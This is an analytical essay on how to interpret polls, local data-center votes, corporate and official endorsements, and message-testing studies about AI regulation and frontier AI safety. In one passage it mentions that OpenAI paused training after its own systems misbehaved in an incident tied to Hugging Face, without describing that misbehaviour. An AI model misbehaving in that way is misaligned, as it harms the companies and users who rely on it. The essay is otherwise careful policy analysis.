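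General worry about AI can't explain all of the opposition to local data centers. NDTV Profit reports that two-thirds of voters expected AI to harm society more than help it, and the Cato Institute's figures for three states are lower, between 55% and 58%. Even if the higher figure is right, at least 9% of voters must have opposed a local data center without expecting AI to do more harm than good. Local worries probably can't explain all of the opposition either, since AI safeguards reduced it in the AI Policy Institute's June survey.

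A pollster could test how much AI itself matters by telling one random half of a sample that a proposed building would train AI models and the other half that it would store bank records.

Cygnal's survey suggests that voters may want tougher treatment of AI companies as well as fewer data centers. Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, and respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. But the question presupposed that Democrats should crack down on some industry, and "crack down" could mean anything from higher taxes to a ban. Taken with the finding that 1% said AI drove their vote, the responses describe people who would welcome a strict law but wouldn't punish a politician for failing to pass one.

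Legislators may act on the results anyway, because they can't separate these explanations either. Alex Jacquez of the advocacy group Groundwork Collective expects members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than the industry's money. But Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, warned against treating the local votes as a national mandate, because some parts of the country want the investment.

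### Whether anyone voted on frontier AI safety

None of the 41 local contests was about testing, licensing or pausing frontier AI. A 25-megawatt limit restricts where companies can train and run large models, but it also applies to a data center that streams films, and a company can build in the next county. These measures therefore gave voters who wanted to slow down AI for safety reasons only an imprecise and indirect way to do so.

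Candidates came somewhat closer. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligence and a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI. He also called AI the most important issue of the election, but he explicitly tied it to jobs and affordability, so a voter could strongly support him because of AI and have no interest in superintelligence. Wiener's best-known AI law concerns transparency at the companies that build frontier models. That is much closer to the subject than Rutinel's Colorado law, which deals mainly with discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring. All three also took positions on dozens of other issues, and the election results don't show how many votes each position won.

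Ohio may hold a statewide vote on data centers. WVXU reports that campaigners are collecting signatures for a constitutional amendment that would prohibit large data centers in the state. The vote would include towns where nobody asked for a local vote, so it would measure opinion in Ohio much better than the 21 local contests did. But even if the amendment passed by a large majority, companies could still release untested models from data centers in other states.

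## Judging endorsements by companies, officials and researchers

Someone who tells a pollster that AI is dangerous can rarely do much about it afterwards. The head of an AI company can delay a model and a legislator can introduce a bill, so readers can compare what these people endorse with what they do. Five questions help with the comparison:

1. Does the endorsement name a measure?
2. Would the measure cost the endorser anything?
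3. Could an outsider check whether the endorser complied?
4. Is there a date?
5. What has the endorser done on actual bills?

The 2023 CAIS statement names no policy measure, so readers have no cost to weigh, no action to check and no deadline. How the executives who signed it acted on specific bills is the best evidence of what they were prepared to support. Opposition to a single bill proves little, though, because a signatory may doubt that the bill would work, object to its cost or distrust the body that would enforce it.

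### Company heads and actual bills

California's SB 1047 was the signatories' first major chance to back a law. Scott Wiener, then a state senator, proposed it in 2024. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write safety plans, let outside auditors check them and keep the ability to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that it concentrated on the largest models and could miss dangerous uses of smaller ones.

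Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei had all signed the CAIS statement, but their companies took different positions on the bill. OpenAI and Google opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments in July 2024 and got some of them. Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the benefits of the new version probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain.

OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate frontier AI. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, warned in a letter to Wiener that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that he would also prefer a federal law, but that Congress hadn't passed one.

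A preference for federal over state law can't explain the change in Altman's statements on federal rules. In May 2023, two weeks before CAIS published its sentence, he told a Senate hearing that a new agency should license the most capable models. In May 2025, he told another hearing that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead. He may have changed his mind as Chinese competition grew. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety rules. Its response to a bill with actual requirements will show how strict it wants those rules to be.

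In 2025 California passed SB 53, a milder law that makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it before the final vote. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they already followed certain federal or European arrangements, a much more specific objection than the one it had made a year earlier.

A large company might support regulation because it hurts smaller rivals more. SB 53 and New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, offer some evidence against this motive. According to Lawfare, Amodei points out that their main duties apply only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, which includes Anthropic but excludes most start-ups. But start-ups dispute that the threshold frees them from extra compliance work, so the motive remains possible.

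Anthropic has since asked for stricter rules than these. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that frontier developers publish regular reports on their overall risk and pay at least one qualified outside evaluator to review them. Amodei also opposes broad preemption, in which a federal law stops states from passing their own. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants any federal bill to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with it. An executive who only wanted to avoid regulation would have little reason to give up that protection from liability.

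An executive's personal donations are evidence of the executive's views, not necessarily the company's. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has given his own money to Leading the Future, while Anthropic gave to Public First as a company. It would be wrong to write that OpenAI paid for Leading the Future's advertisements, although a reader may reasonably wonder how much Brockman's views influence OpenAI's policy.

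### A pledge withdrawn and a letter signed

Companies can also make commitments that no law requires. In a statement on the 2025 Paris AI summit, Anthropic welcomed the voluntary safety plans of more than 16 frontier companies, but said governments needed to enforce transparency about them. Its own plan, the Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities.

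Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Its reasoning resembles the usual objection to a national pause, that careless developers would carry on while careful ones stopped. But competitors existed in 2023 too, and the pledge became inconvenient only once the models were powerful enough for it to matter. The pledge named a measure that would have greatly burdened Anthropic, but Anthropic judged its own compliance and could withdraw the pledge at any time.

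The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* of 28 July 2026 addresses the same problem of competition. Its signatories, who work at the leading AI companies, warn that AI may soon automate AI research and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the letter as a request for help with tools to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary.

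This request is more specific than the CAIS statement, because a government could fund such work next year and anyone could see whether it had. But signing the letter commits a company to nothing, and the letter sets no date for developing the tools or using them. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thezvi prints the full text and stresses that it is a request to prepare, and that signatories needn't want a slowdown now.

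The signatories' comments show how much they can still disagree. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know whether or when slowing down would be necessary. His colleague Leo Gao wrote that survival depends on coordinating to slow down. Another colleague, Micah Carroll, thought the world might urgently need a slowdown or even an indefinite ban. A bill imposing a one-year pause could easily divide them.

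The companies' endorsements differ in a similar way. OpenAI supported the letter but placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future". Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed, cited its own research on self-improving AI as a reason to build the tools. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the wording too soft, objecting that "emerging risks" could mean today's hacking incidents or the end of humanity, depending on the reader. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it as necessary to get so many signatures.

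Those signatures came from a small share of the workforce. One count on the evening of publication found 546 signatories at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. These were 9.8%, 3.3% and 1.9% of staff respectively, based on headcounts from LinkedIn. The other employees may have disagreed, feared for their jobs or never seen the letter. The signatures don't show how many fall into each group, but a survey of a random sample of staff could.

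Some actions that summer required more sacrifice than a signature. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said that the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. This shows that a company will pause training when its own systems misbehave, but not that it would do so for a danger that hasn't yet embarrassed it.

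### One step matched, two left open

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further than the letter by arguing that companies must slow the improvement of their models now. His essay of September proposes three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
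- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Amodei says the others require other companies or governments. He also expects coordinated pacing to give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so by his own account the slowdown would put Anthropic at little disadvantage to its rivals. Admitting evaluators is riskier for the company, because they may see trade secrets or publish embarrassing findings.

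Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman replied that he agreed with the need to pace the frontier and that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. The headline that rival companies back a slowdown is therefore true of the general idea, but OpenAI's only new commitment was to let evaluators in.

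Evaluators can also make a promise easier to check. In November, Amodei reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had begun working with them. Mowshowitz welcomed this but wrote that the companies weren't providing full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property. The evaluators are better placed to judge this than Mowshowitz, who is an outside commentator. If they published what each company had refused to show them, readers could see how much of its promise each company had kept.

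The November essay also turns part of the plan into principles for legislation. Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments, testing with audits, and embedded evaluators. He also wants speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human control, and some way to pace development across the whole frontier. Each principle names a kind of measure, but legislators would still have to decide where to set the speed limits.

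Amodei also says that halting AI development is infeasible and undesirable, so it is wrong to cite him as a supporter of a pause. One of his reasons is that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if it bound every relevant party. If so, his objection is mainly to a unilateral pause. Otherwise, he values continued development for other reasons, and a treaty with China wouldn't change his mind.

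#### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six technology executives signed a voluntary accord on what the White House calls "super intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the signatories as Amodei, Musk, Brockman for OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Their companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

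These are real measures, and some will cost money. The main weakness is how they are checked. The auditor assesses whether a company's controls work "as intended", so a company with weak controls could pass. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord has no government-appointed auditor or single testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." None of the commitments has a deadline, and no court can enforce them.

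Zuckerberg's explanation was that several layers of audit should give people more confidence that each company's technology will work as intended. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the accord's signatories also accept that it may make sense to turn its steps into law as the technology evolves, and promise to take them whether or not a law requires it.

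### Telling an objection from a substitute

A company that endorses caution but opposes a bill may have good reasons. It may think the bill is badly drafted, or want one federal law instead of 50 state laws. A less innocent explanation is that the company offers the endorsement as a substitute for regulation, to persuade legislators that they needn't act. The Western Journal presents the accord as partly an attempt to avoid "the heavy hand of regulation". That is the newspaper's interpretation and doesn't show what each signatory intended.

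Different evidence bears on each explanation. A company that really objects to a bill's details should be able to name the clause, propose other wording and change its position if legislators accept that wording. Anthropic did this on SB 1047. A company that really prefers federal rules should support a federal bill about as strict as the state law it opposes, and should be reluctant to block state laws before Congress has passed a replacement. If it publicly asks for a federal law but lobbies against every draft, its stated preference looks like a way to delay.

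The accord allows an unusually clear test of whether its signatories support binding rules. Suppose Congress wrote the accord's four layers of control into a bill, with a deadline and a fine. The signatories have already promised to adopt these controls, so complying should cost them little extra. They could still object to the size of the fine or the definition of an auditor, but a company that opposed every binding version would show that it valued being free to drop the controls.

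How much should one act of opposition count? Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a company sincerely wants good rules or is trying to avoid them. Suppose also that a sincere company would oppose 60% of bills, since many are poorly drafted, and an avoiding company 90%. If the company opposes one bill, the chance that it is avoiding rules rises only from 50% to 60%:

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6

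If it opposes five bills in a row, the chance rises to about 88%. If it supports the first bill it faces, the chance falls to 20%. These percentages are invented, and the calculation treats each decision as independent. Opposition to five bills with the same drafting error would count for little more than opposition to one. Support for a bill that is certain to fail counts for much less, because the company gives up nothing by offering it.

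### Officials

Legislators have a clearer way to act on their concern, but most can't pass a law on their own. In the United Kingdom, more than 100 parliamentarians had backed a statement from the campaign group ControlAI by December 2025. The statement cites the extinction warning and calls for the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. It names a type of measure but doesn't specify what companies would have to do, who would enforce the rules or when.

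The governing Labour Party made that promise in its 2024 manifesto. Yet the government's 7 September 2026 update on its AI work listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator. The government has argued that existing regulators already oversee AI in their own fields. This arrangement may be adequate for a medical device, but it leaves nobody clearly responsible for a general-purpose model before its release.

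The missing bill doesn't show that the signatories were insincere, because they made up only roughly 7% of the two Houses and the government controls most of the parliamentary timetable. A fairer test is what each of them did with their powers to table amendments, question ministers or introduce their own bills. A minister who signed and then left a bill out of the government's programme would have much more to explain than a backbencher.

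Some American officials have a stronger record than their latest statement suggests. In a September 2026 letter (New York State Assembly, 2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI called on companies to work together to pace development. The request is voluntary and nearly as general as the July letter. But these lawmakers had already passed binding laws, so nobody could reasonably suspect them of offering cooperation in place of regulation. They thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, and a single state can't impose it.

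In Congress, the missing date may be tactical. An article on the website of Rep. Lieu, who signed the CAIS statement, reported before the elections that many senior Democrats privately wanted to wait until the next Congress to publish a frontier AI bill, because they expected to have more power by then. Their party has since won both chambers, so this explanation will no longer hold if no text appears in 2027.

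#### A survey of local officials

In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) asked the same type of official both general and specific questions. They surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and cities in spring 2022 and a separate sample of 504 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats.

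The officials also judged whether particular federal policies would benefit the country. The table combines both years.

| Proposal | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Government regulation of AI in general | 64% |
| Stricter data privacy rules | 80% |
| Retraining for workers at risk from automation | 76% |
| Rules to ensure that AI in use is safe, robust and fair | 72% |
| Stronger antitrust policies | 58% |
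| Stricter requirements for AI in judicial decisions | 55% |
| Bias audits of AI used in hiring | 52% |
| Universal basic income | 24% |

Three of the policies were more popular than regulation in general and four were less popular, so an official's support for "regulation" was a poor guide to whether they supported any one policy. The most popular policies were also fairly vague, and none of these short descriptions included a cost.

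General support for regulation rose by 18 points over time, but Hatz and colleagues found no statistically significant change in support for any specific policy. The officials may have become more willing to endorse regulation without settling on what it should contain. The survey could also have missed moderate changes, because each official saw only five of the 15 policies. That left about 170 answers per policy each year, so a change of less than about 11 points could easily be due to chance.

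Democrats and Republicans in the survey gave similar answers about most of AI's likely effects, but Democrats were more supportive of most of the policies, so two officials can share the same worry and vote on opposite sides. More than half of respondents also felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, so many could probably have been persuaded to change their answers. The survey is now dated, and it didn't cover the state legislators or members of Congress who write frontier AI laws.

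### Researchers

Surveys of researchers can seem to contradict the long list of scientists who signed the CAIS statement. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses from people who had published AI research. Only 3.4% of answers to the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" mentioned existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

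A survey that asks people whether they agree with a prepared statement gives a very different impression. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts whether technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and about 77% agreed.

The format of the questions can explain most of this difference, as it did when election polls asked voters either to rate issues or to name the most important one. Suppose 77 of 100 researchers think catastrophic risk deserves concern. If 73 of those 77 worry more about something else, such as fraud or propaganda, 77% will agree with the prepared statement, but only 4% will name catastrophic risk when an open question asks for their biggest concern. People answering an open question also have to think of extinction unprompted, and people's tendency to agree with whatever statement they are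 shown can raise agreement with a prepared one.

How researchers sort open answers also matters. O'Donovan and colleagues counted "alignment and control", the worry that AI won't follow human values or stay under human control, separately from existential risk, and 4.0% of answers fell into that category. Since one answer could fall into up to three categories, between 4.0% and 7.4% of answers mentioned existential risk, alignment and control, or both. A broader definition would raise the figure further, but these worries would still be a small minority of the answers.

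Agreement with the prepared sentence may also be shallow. In Field's survey, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, so at least 20% held this view and still thought researchers should be concerned. The survey defined artificial general intelligence as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists, and 42% agreed that it was too far away to worry about. Someone can sincerely want a few specialists to study a remote danger and still see no need for a law.

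Neither sample represents all AI researchers. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 authors, and the responses they analysed came to about 4% of that number. Field emailed 1,090 people and heard back from about 10%, including a group of AI safety researchers from a fellowship. The larger survey ran in June and July 2024, before the incidents of 2026, so its 3.4% figure shouldn't appear in a headline about what researchers think now.

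Even a worry about regulation doesn't show which policy a researcher supports. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 4.0% of answers concerned regulation, but that category included both fears of too little regulation and fears of too much. Two-thirds of respondents agreed that the creators of AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects, which might mean legal liability or only a moral duty.

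Statements written for people to endorse can come closer to policy. *Coordinated Pausing* cites an earlier survey of 51 experts, in which 93% thought that AI laboratories should pause development if they detected "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". Such a pause is a specific measure that would be costly for a laboratory. But the statement doesn't specify who would decide whether a capability was dangerous enough, and an expert who agreed with it might set the threshold so high that no laboratory would ever have to pause.

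## Reporting public concern and choosing messages

An adviser who briefs a minister and a campaigner who writes a leaflet use evidence about public concern for different purposes. The adviser has to describe opinion accurately, while the campaigner needs to know which messages change what people support or do.

### What each kind of evidence permits

A poll summary is usually safe if it keeps the date, the population and the verb of the original question. A writer shouldn't report that people "demand" a law when they "agreed" with a sentence. This table gives the strongest claim that each of six results permits and the question an adviser should ask next.

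| Kind of evidence | Strongest claim it permits | Next question |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a general statement | In June 2023, 59% of US adults agreed that AI extinction risk should be a global priority | Which measures do the same people support? |
| Support for regulation | In summer 2026, 68% of US adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI | Which rule do they want, and who should enforce it? |
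| Forced choice | In June 2026, likely US voters preferred mandatory standards to a temporary ban by 66% to 21% | What happens if the alternative changes? |
| Support at a named cost | In April 2026, most US voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead | How large and how likely a loss would they accept? |
| Priority ranking | In October 2026, 21% of US adults put AI among five issues for the government to focus on | Would they change their vote over it? |
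| Vote | In November 2026, voters in 40 of 41 local contests chose more limits on data centers | Would they vote the same way on a different measure, or in a different place? |

The rows aren't ranked by strength of evidence. A vote is the best evidence of opinion on the exact measure on the ballot, but an ordinary poll question about testing is better evidence of support for the 90-day testing rule than a vote to limit data centers is.

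### A briefing note, corrected line by line

Suppose a British official drafts this note for a minister:

> The public backs a pause in AI development because most people call AI risk a global priority. They accept that progress will be slower. A government that refuses to act will lose votes.

*"Most people call AI risk a global priority."* If the official is relying on the 59% who agreed with the CAIS statement, the figure is more than three years old and comes from the United States, not Britain. It also measures agreement with a prepared statement. Rethink Priorities (2024) asked British adults to name, without prompting, the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. Only 9% mentioned AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, and 37% for pandemics. The two questions are too different to show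 that Britons worry less than Americans, but a minister who reads "most people" would probably be surprised by the 9%.

*"The public backs a pause."* A direct question about a pause is better evidence for this message than a general statement of priority. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports a September 2026 Opinium poll in which 37% of UK adults thought companies should pause development of the most powerful AI systems until stronger safeguards were in place, and 18% thought development should stop altogether. If these were two answers to the same question, as the article implies, 55% wanted at least a pause, though some of the 18% might reject a pause as too weak. The article doesn't give the sample size or the other answer options, so the official should get Opinium's full tables before quoting the 55%.

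A report of the Opinium figures should not say that people want a pause "because" of a particular worry, since the figures don't show their reasons. Some may be thinking of jobs or fake images.

*"They accept that progress will be slower."* Some evidence supports this. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports that two-thirds of the public told King's College London that AI companies should be closely regulated, even if that slows development. King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) dates the fieldwork to 16–29 April. But close regulation is much milder than a pause, and the finding doesn't specify how long the delay would be or what people would lose.

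None of this evidence supports the prediction that "a government that refuses to act will lose votes." *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United Kingdom. People ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. AI may have moved up after the incidents of 2026, but the official would need a recent British ranking to say so.

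A corrected note might read:

In September 2026, 37% of UK adults told Opinium that development of the most powerful AI should pause until stronger safeguards are in place, and 18% said it should stop altogether. A larger share, 69%, wanted more regulation of AI in general. In April, two-thirds said AI companies should be closely regulated even if that slows development. We don't know why people want a pause, how long a pause they would accept or whether the issue would affect their vote.

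The note no longer includes the American poll. That poll would be useful background in a note on how people see the risk, but it adds nothing to a direct British question about a pause.

### Dismissing a policy because few people fear extinction

People can want AI regulated without thinking of it as a likely cause of extinction. Only 9% of the public named AI as a likely cause in one poll, but in the Opinium poll 69% wanted more regulation of AI and 6% wanted less. If both results had come from the same people, at least 60% would have wanted more regulation without naming AI as a likely cause of extinction. The polls were about two years apart, so the 60% is only an illustration. Still, another official who concluded from the 9% that there is no demand for rules would be making the opposite mistake, and would be badly wrong on any plausible figures.

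An American project found the same thing for particular measures. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that respondents supported six interventions whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks from future AI:

- tests of AI systems by the Department of Energy
- mandatory reports of worrying incidents
- a "kill switch" that companies could use in a crisis
- stronger export controls on AI chips
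- freedom for states to pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing
- more say for citizens over data centers

Worry might still affect how strongly people support these measures, since two groups can both favour a measure without being equally committed to it. Low worry also matters if the policy would be very expensive, because worried people may accept a higher cost.

### What moves people from concern to action

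The problem for campaigners is that many people are already concerned and say they support regulation, but few do anything about it. Several studies have tested which messages might lead more of them to act.

#### The Social Change Lab trial

The LessWrong post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomised trial, dated March 2026, by Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements. The trial measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about different harms from AI. The researchers preregistered it, recording their plans before they collected the data. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

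These scores rank the messages but aren't effect sizes. The post doesn't explain what 0 and 100 mean, so we can't conclude that the environmental message was seven times as effective as the extinction message. Suppose 0 stands for people who read nothing and 100 for the most effective message. On a seven-point scale of willingness, people who read nothing might average 4.00, those who read about extinction 4.07 and those who read about the environment 4.50. The averages could also be 4.00, 4.28 and 6.00. Extinction scores 14 in both cases, but the choice of message would make little difference in the first and a large one in the second.

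By the end of the study, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Roughly 3% signed in the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, though the two procedures may have required very different amounts of effort. The post gives only the total, so we can't tell whether the harms at the top of the index also produced the most signatures. The Lab director's Manifund proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, planned for eight groups in each country. If the British trial kept that number, each group had about 430 people, and a gap of less than about six percentage points between two groups' signing rates could be due to chance.

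Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, according to the post. But people who were already inclined to act may also get angry more easily, so this doesn't show that campaigners can get people to act by making them angry. People were also more likely to act on harms that are happening now and on harms to others, especially those they feel responsible for.

Readers should check the Lab's own report before they quote the index, because the post isn't fully reliable on other research. It credits Trippenbach and colleagues with the idea that extinction fails as a message because it leaves no victim to rescue, but their point is that people have no personal experience to relate it to. The post also says that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, while Trippenbach and colleagues describe it as steady at around 60% in various polls.

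The post cites real campaigns as further evidence for the trial's result. About 300 people joined a London protest organised by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, while more than 1,800 signed a petition against one data center in Pennsylvania. But signing a petition takes much less time than attending a protest, so the petition would probably have attracted more people even if the public cared equally about both issues.

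Concern about a harm doesn't reliably show whether people will act on it. In The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026), academics who follow campaigns against AI report that Social Change Lab found the most concern about AI-enabled warfare. They infer that warfare is the risk most likely to lead to protest. They may be right, but job losses give a reason to doubt the inference. In many surveys, people mention jobs first when asked about harms from AI, yet jobs scored well below the environment on the Lab's index.

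#### Eighteen messages compared

Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 people in the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. Each respondent answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time, so each person saw a typical message three or four times. This method, called maximum difference scaling or MaxDiff, prevents people from rating every message highly.

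Jobs ranked first, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. Extinction came last overall, but it was second to last in some groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. The paper's abstract, however, describes it as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics".

MaxDiff measures only relative appeal. If a message about jobs would persuade 12 in 100 people to sign a petition and a message about extinction would persuade 11, most people might still choose the jobs message whenever they saw both. A message can win every comparison without persuading anyone to act. The study had no control group that saw no message, and it didn't measure support for a policy or count signatures.

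Each theme also had only three messages. Mental health scored badly mainly because of one message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average score was zero, which means people chose the other two messages as most compelling about as often as they chose them as least compelling. Different messages about extinction might also have scored better.

The focus groups are a reason for caution about the winning theme, jobs. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs could therefore lead more people to retrain than to contact their representative.

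Trippenbach and colleagues explain the poor result for extinction by arguing that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and engage less with dangers they can't connect to their own lives. They acknowledge that they took these explanations from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence for them with AI.

#### Whether extinction crowds out other concerns

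Some critics object to talk of extinction because they think it distracts people from harms that AI already causes. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants who read about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* reports that people were more worried overall about present problems such as job losses, bias and disinformation than about future catastrophes.

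This is good evidence against the claim that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide between risks. But legislatures do have a fixed amount of time. A month of hearings on extinction may delay a bill on discrimination even if nobody has become less worried about discrimination, and an experiment on individuals can't detect that delay. The results are also about worry, so they don't show whether either kind of message increases support for a law.

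Warnings about extinction may affect some behaviour, too. In the Opinium poll, almost one in four Britons said they had stopped using AI or used it less because of warnings that it could threaten humanity. Most had only cut back. People often misjudge why they changed a habit, or whether they changed it at all, so records of their use would be much better evidence.

#### Severe risks described concretely

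The subjects compared in the studies by Social Change Lab and by Trippenbach and colleagues may also differ in how easily people can picture them. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, reports a test of several stories about harm from AI. The most compelling story was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed. It was also the only hypothetical story, while the others came from news reports.

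So a campaigner may not have to choose between a severe risk and a concrete story. An experiment could test the effect of each by randomly assigning people to one of four messages: a general warning about jobs, a story about one person who lost a job, a general warning about catastrophe, or a story about one victim of a catastrophe. If the two stories did equally well and both beat the general warnings, the problem with extinction messages would be how campaigners write them. If the catastrophe story still did badly, the problem would be their subject.

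In a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans, Brodeur found that negative messages about AI's effect on the environment increased support for regulation and reduced support for subsidies for AI-enabled technology. It made almost no difference whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist. Campaigners may therefore gain less than they expect from having a famous expert deliver the same message.

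### Whether concrete harms lead to the right policy

The case for leading with concrete harms is that legislators rarely act on issues that voters rank low, and that rules passed for one reason can serve another. Trippenbach and colleagues use suicides linked to chatbots as an example. Public anger about these deaths could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. A regulator with these powers could later use them against more severe risks. The LessWrong post gives Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent, because concern about children helped create a system that ministers can extend.

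This approach would also bring in people who reject the extinction argument. One commenter on the post called extinction risk "massively overblown" and refused to join a movement devoted to it, but would join one about harms visible now.

However, people may support a policy only because of a particular harm, and lose interest in the policy if that harm is addressed another way. Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* describes a survey in 11 countries from spring 2024. Support for strict rules on AI at work was highest when job losses brought firms no extra profit, and much lower when AI also created new jobs. A company that promised to hire as many people as it dismissed might therefore win over many supporters of strict rules without making its models any safer. Similarly, cleaner electricity could satisfy someone who opposes data centers because of pollution,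 but it would not make dangerous models less dangerous.

Trippenbach and colleagues warn that a campaign on immediate harms could get no further than age limits for chatbots or parental controls, which calm the public without giving a regulator any lasting power. California's experience in 2025 is a mixed precedent. The state passed one law on companion chatbots and another, SB 53, on the companies that build frontier AI. The two may have helped each other politically, but the state still needed a separate frontier law.

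The number of people a message persuades is therefore the wrong measure by itself. Suppose a message about jobs persuades 60 of every 1,000 readers to sign a petition for AI rules, and a message about extinction persuades 30. The resulting bill requires tests for loss of control but does nothing for workers. If 30% of the jobs signatories and 80% of the extinction signatories still support it, the jobs message has produced 18 supporters and the extinction message 24. These figures are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. A researcher could measure them by using the same petition for every message, naming the testing rule in it, and contacting signatories again after a rival bill had offered them retraining.

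Whether campaigners should lead with concrete harms depends largely on the bill. They can check whether it covers models before release, whether it covers models that a company uses only internally, and whether the regulator can add new kinds of test without a new law. An age limit for chatbots does none of these. A testing agency set up after chatbot suicides would probably cover models before release, and if it could also add new tests without a new law, it could start testing for help with bioweapons a few years later, so leading with children's safety makes sense for a bill like that. Hardly any concrete harm today would explain why a treaty to pause frontier AI is necessary, so its supporters will eventually have to talk about catastrophe.

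The choice of message also depends on the audience. ControlAI, the group behind the British parliamentarians' statement, had only three full-time staff and won the parliamentarians' support by talking about extinction. A legislator may have an hour for a detailed argument, far longer than the ten seconds a voter may give a leaflet.

### What politicians believe about voters

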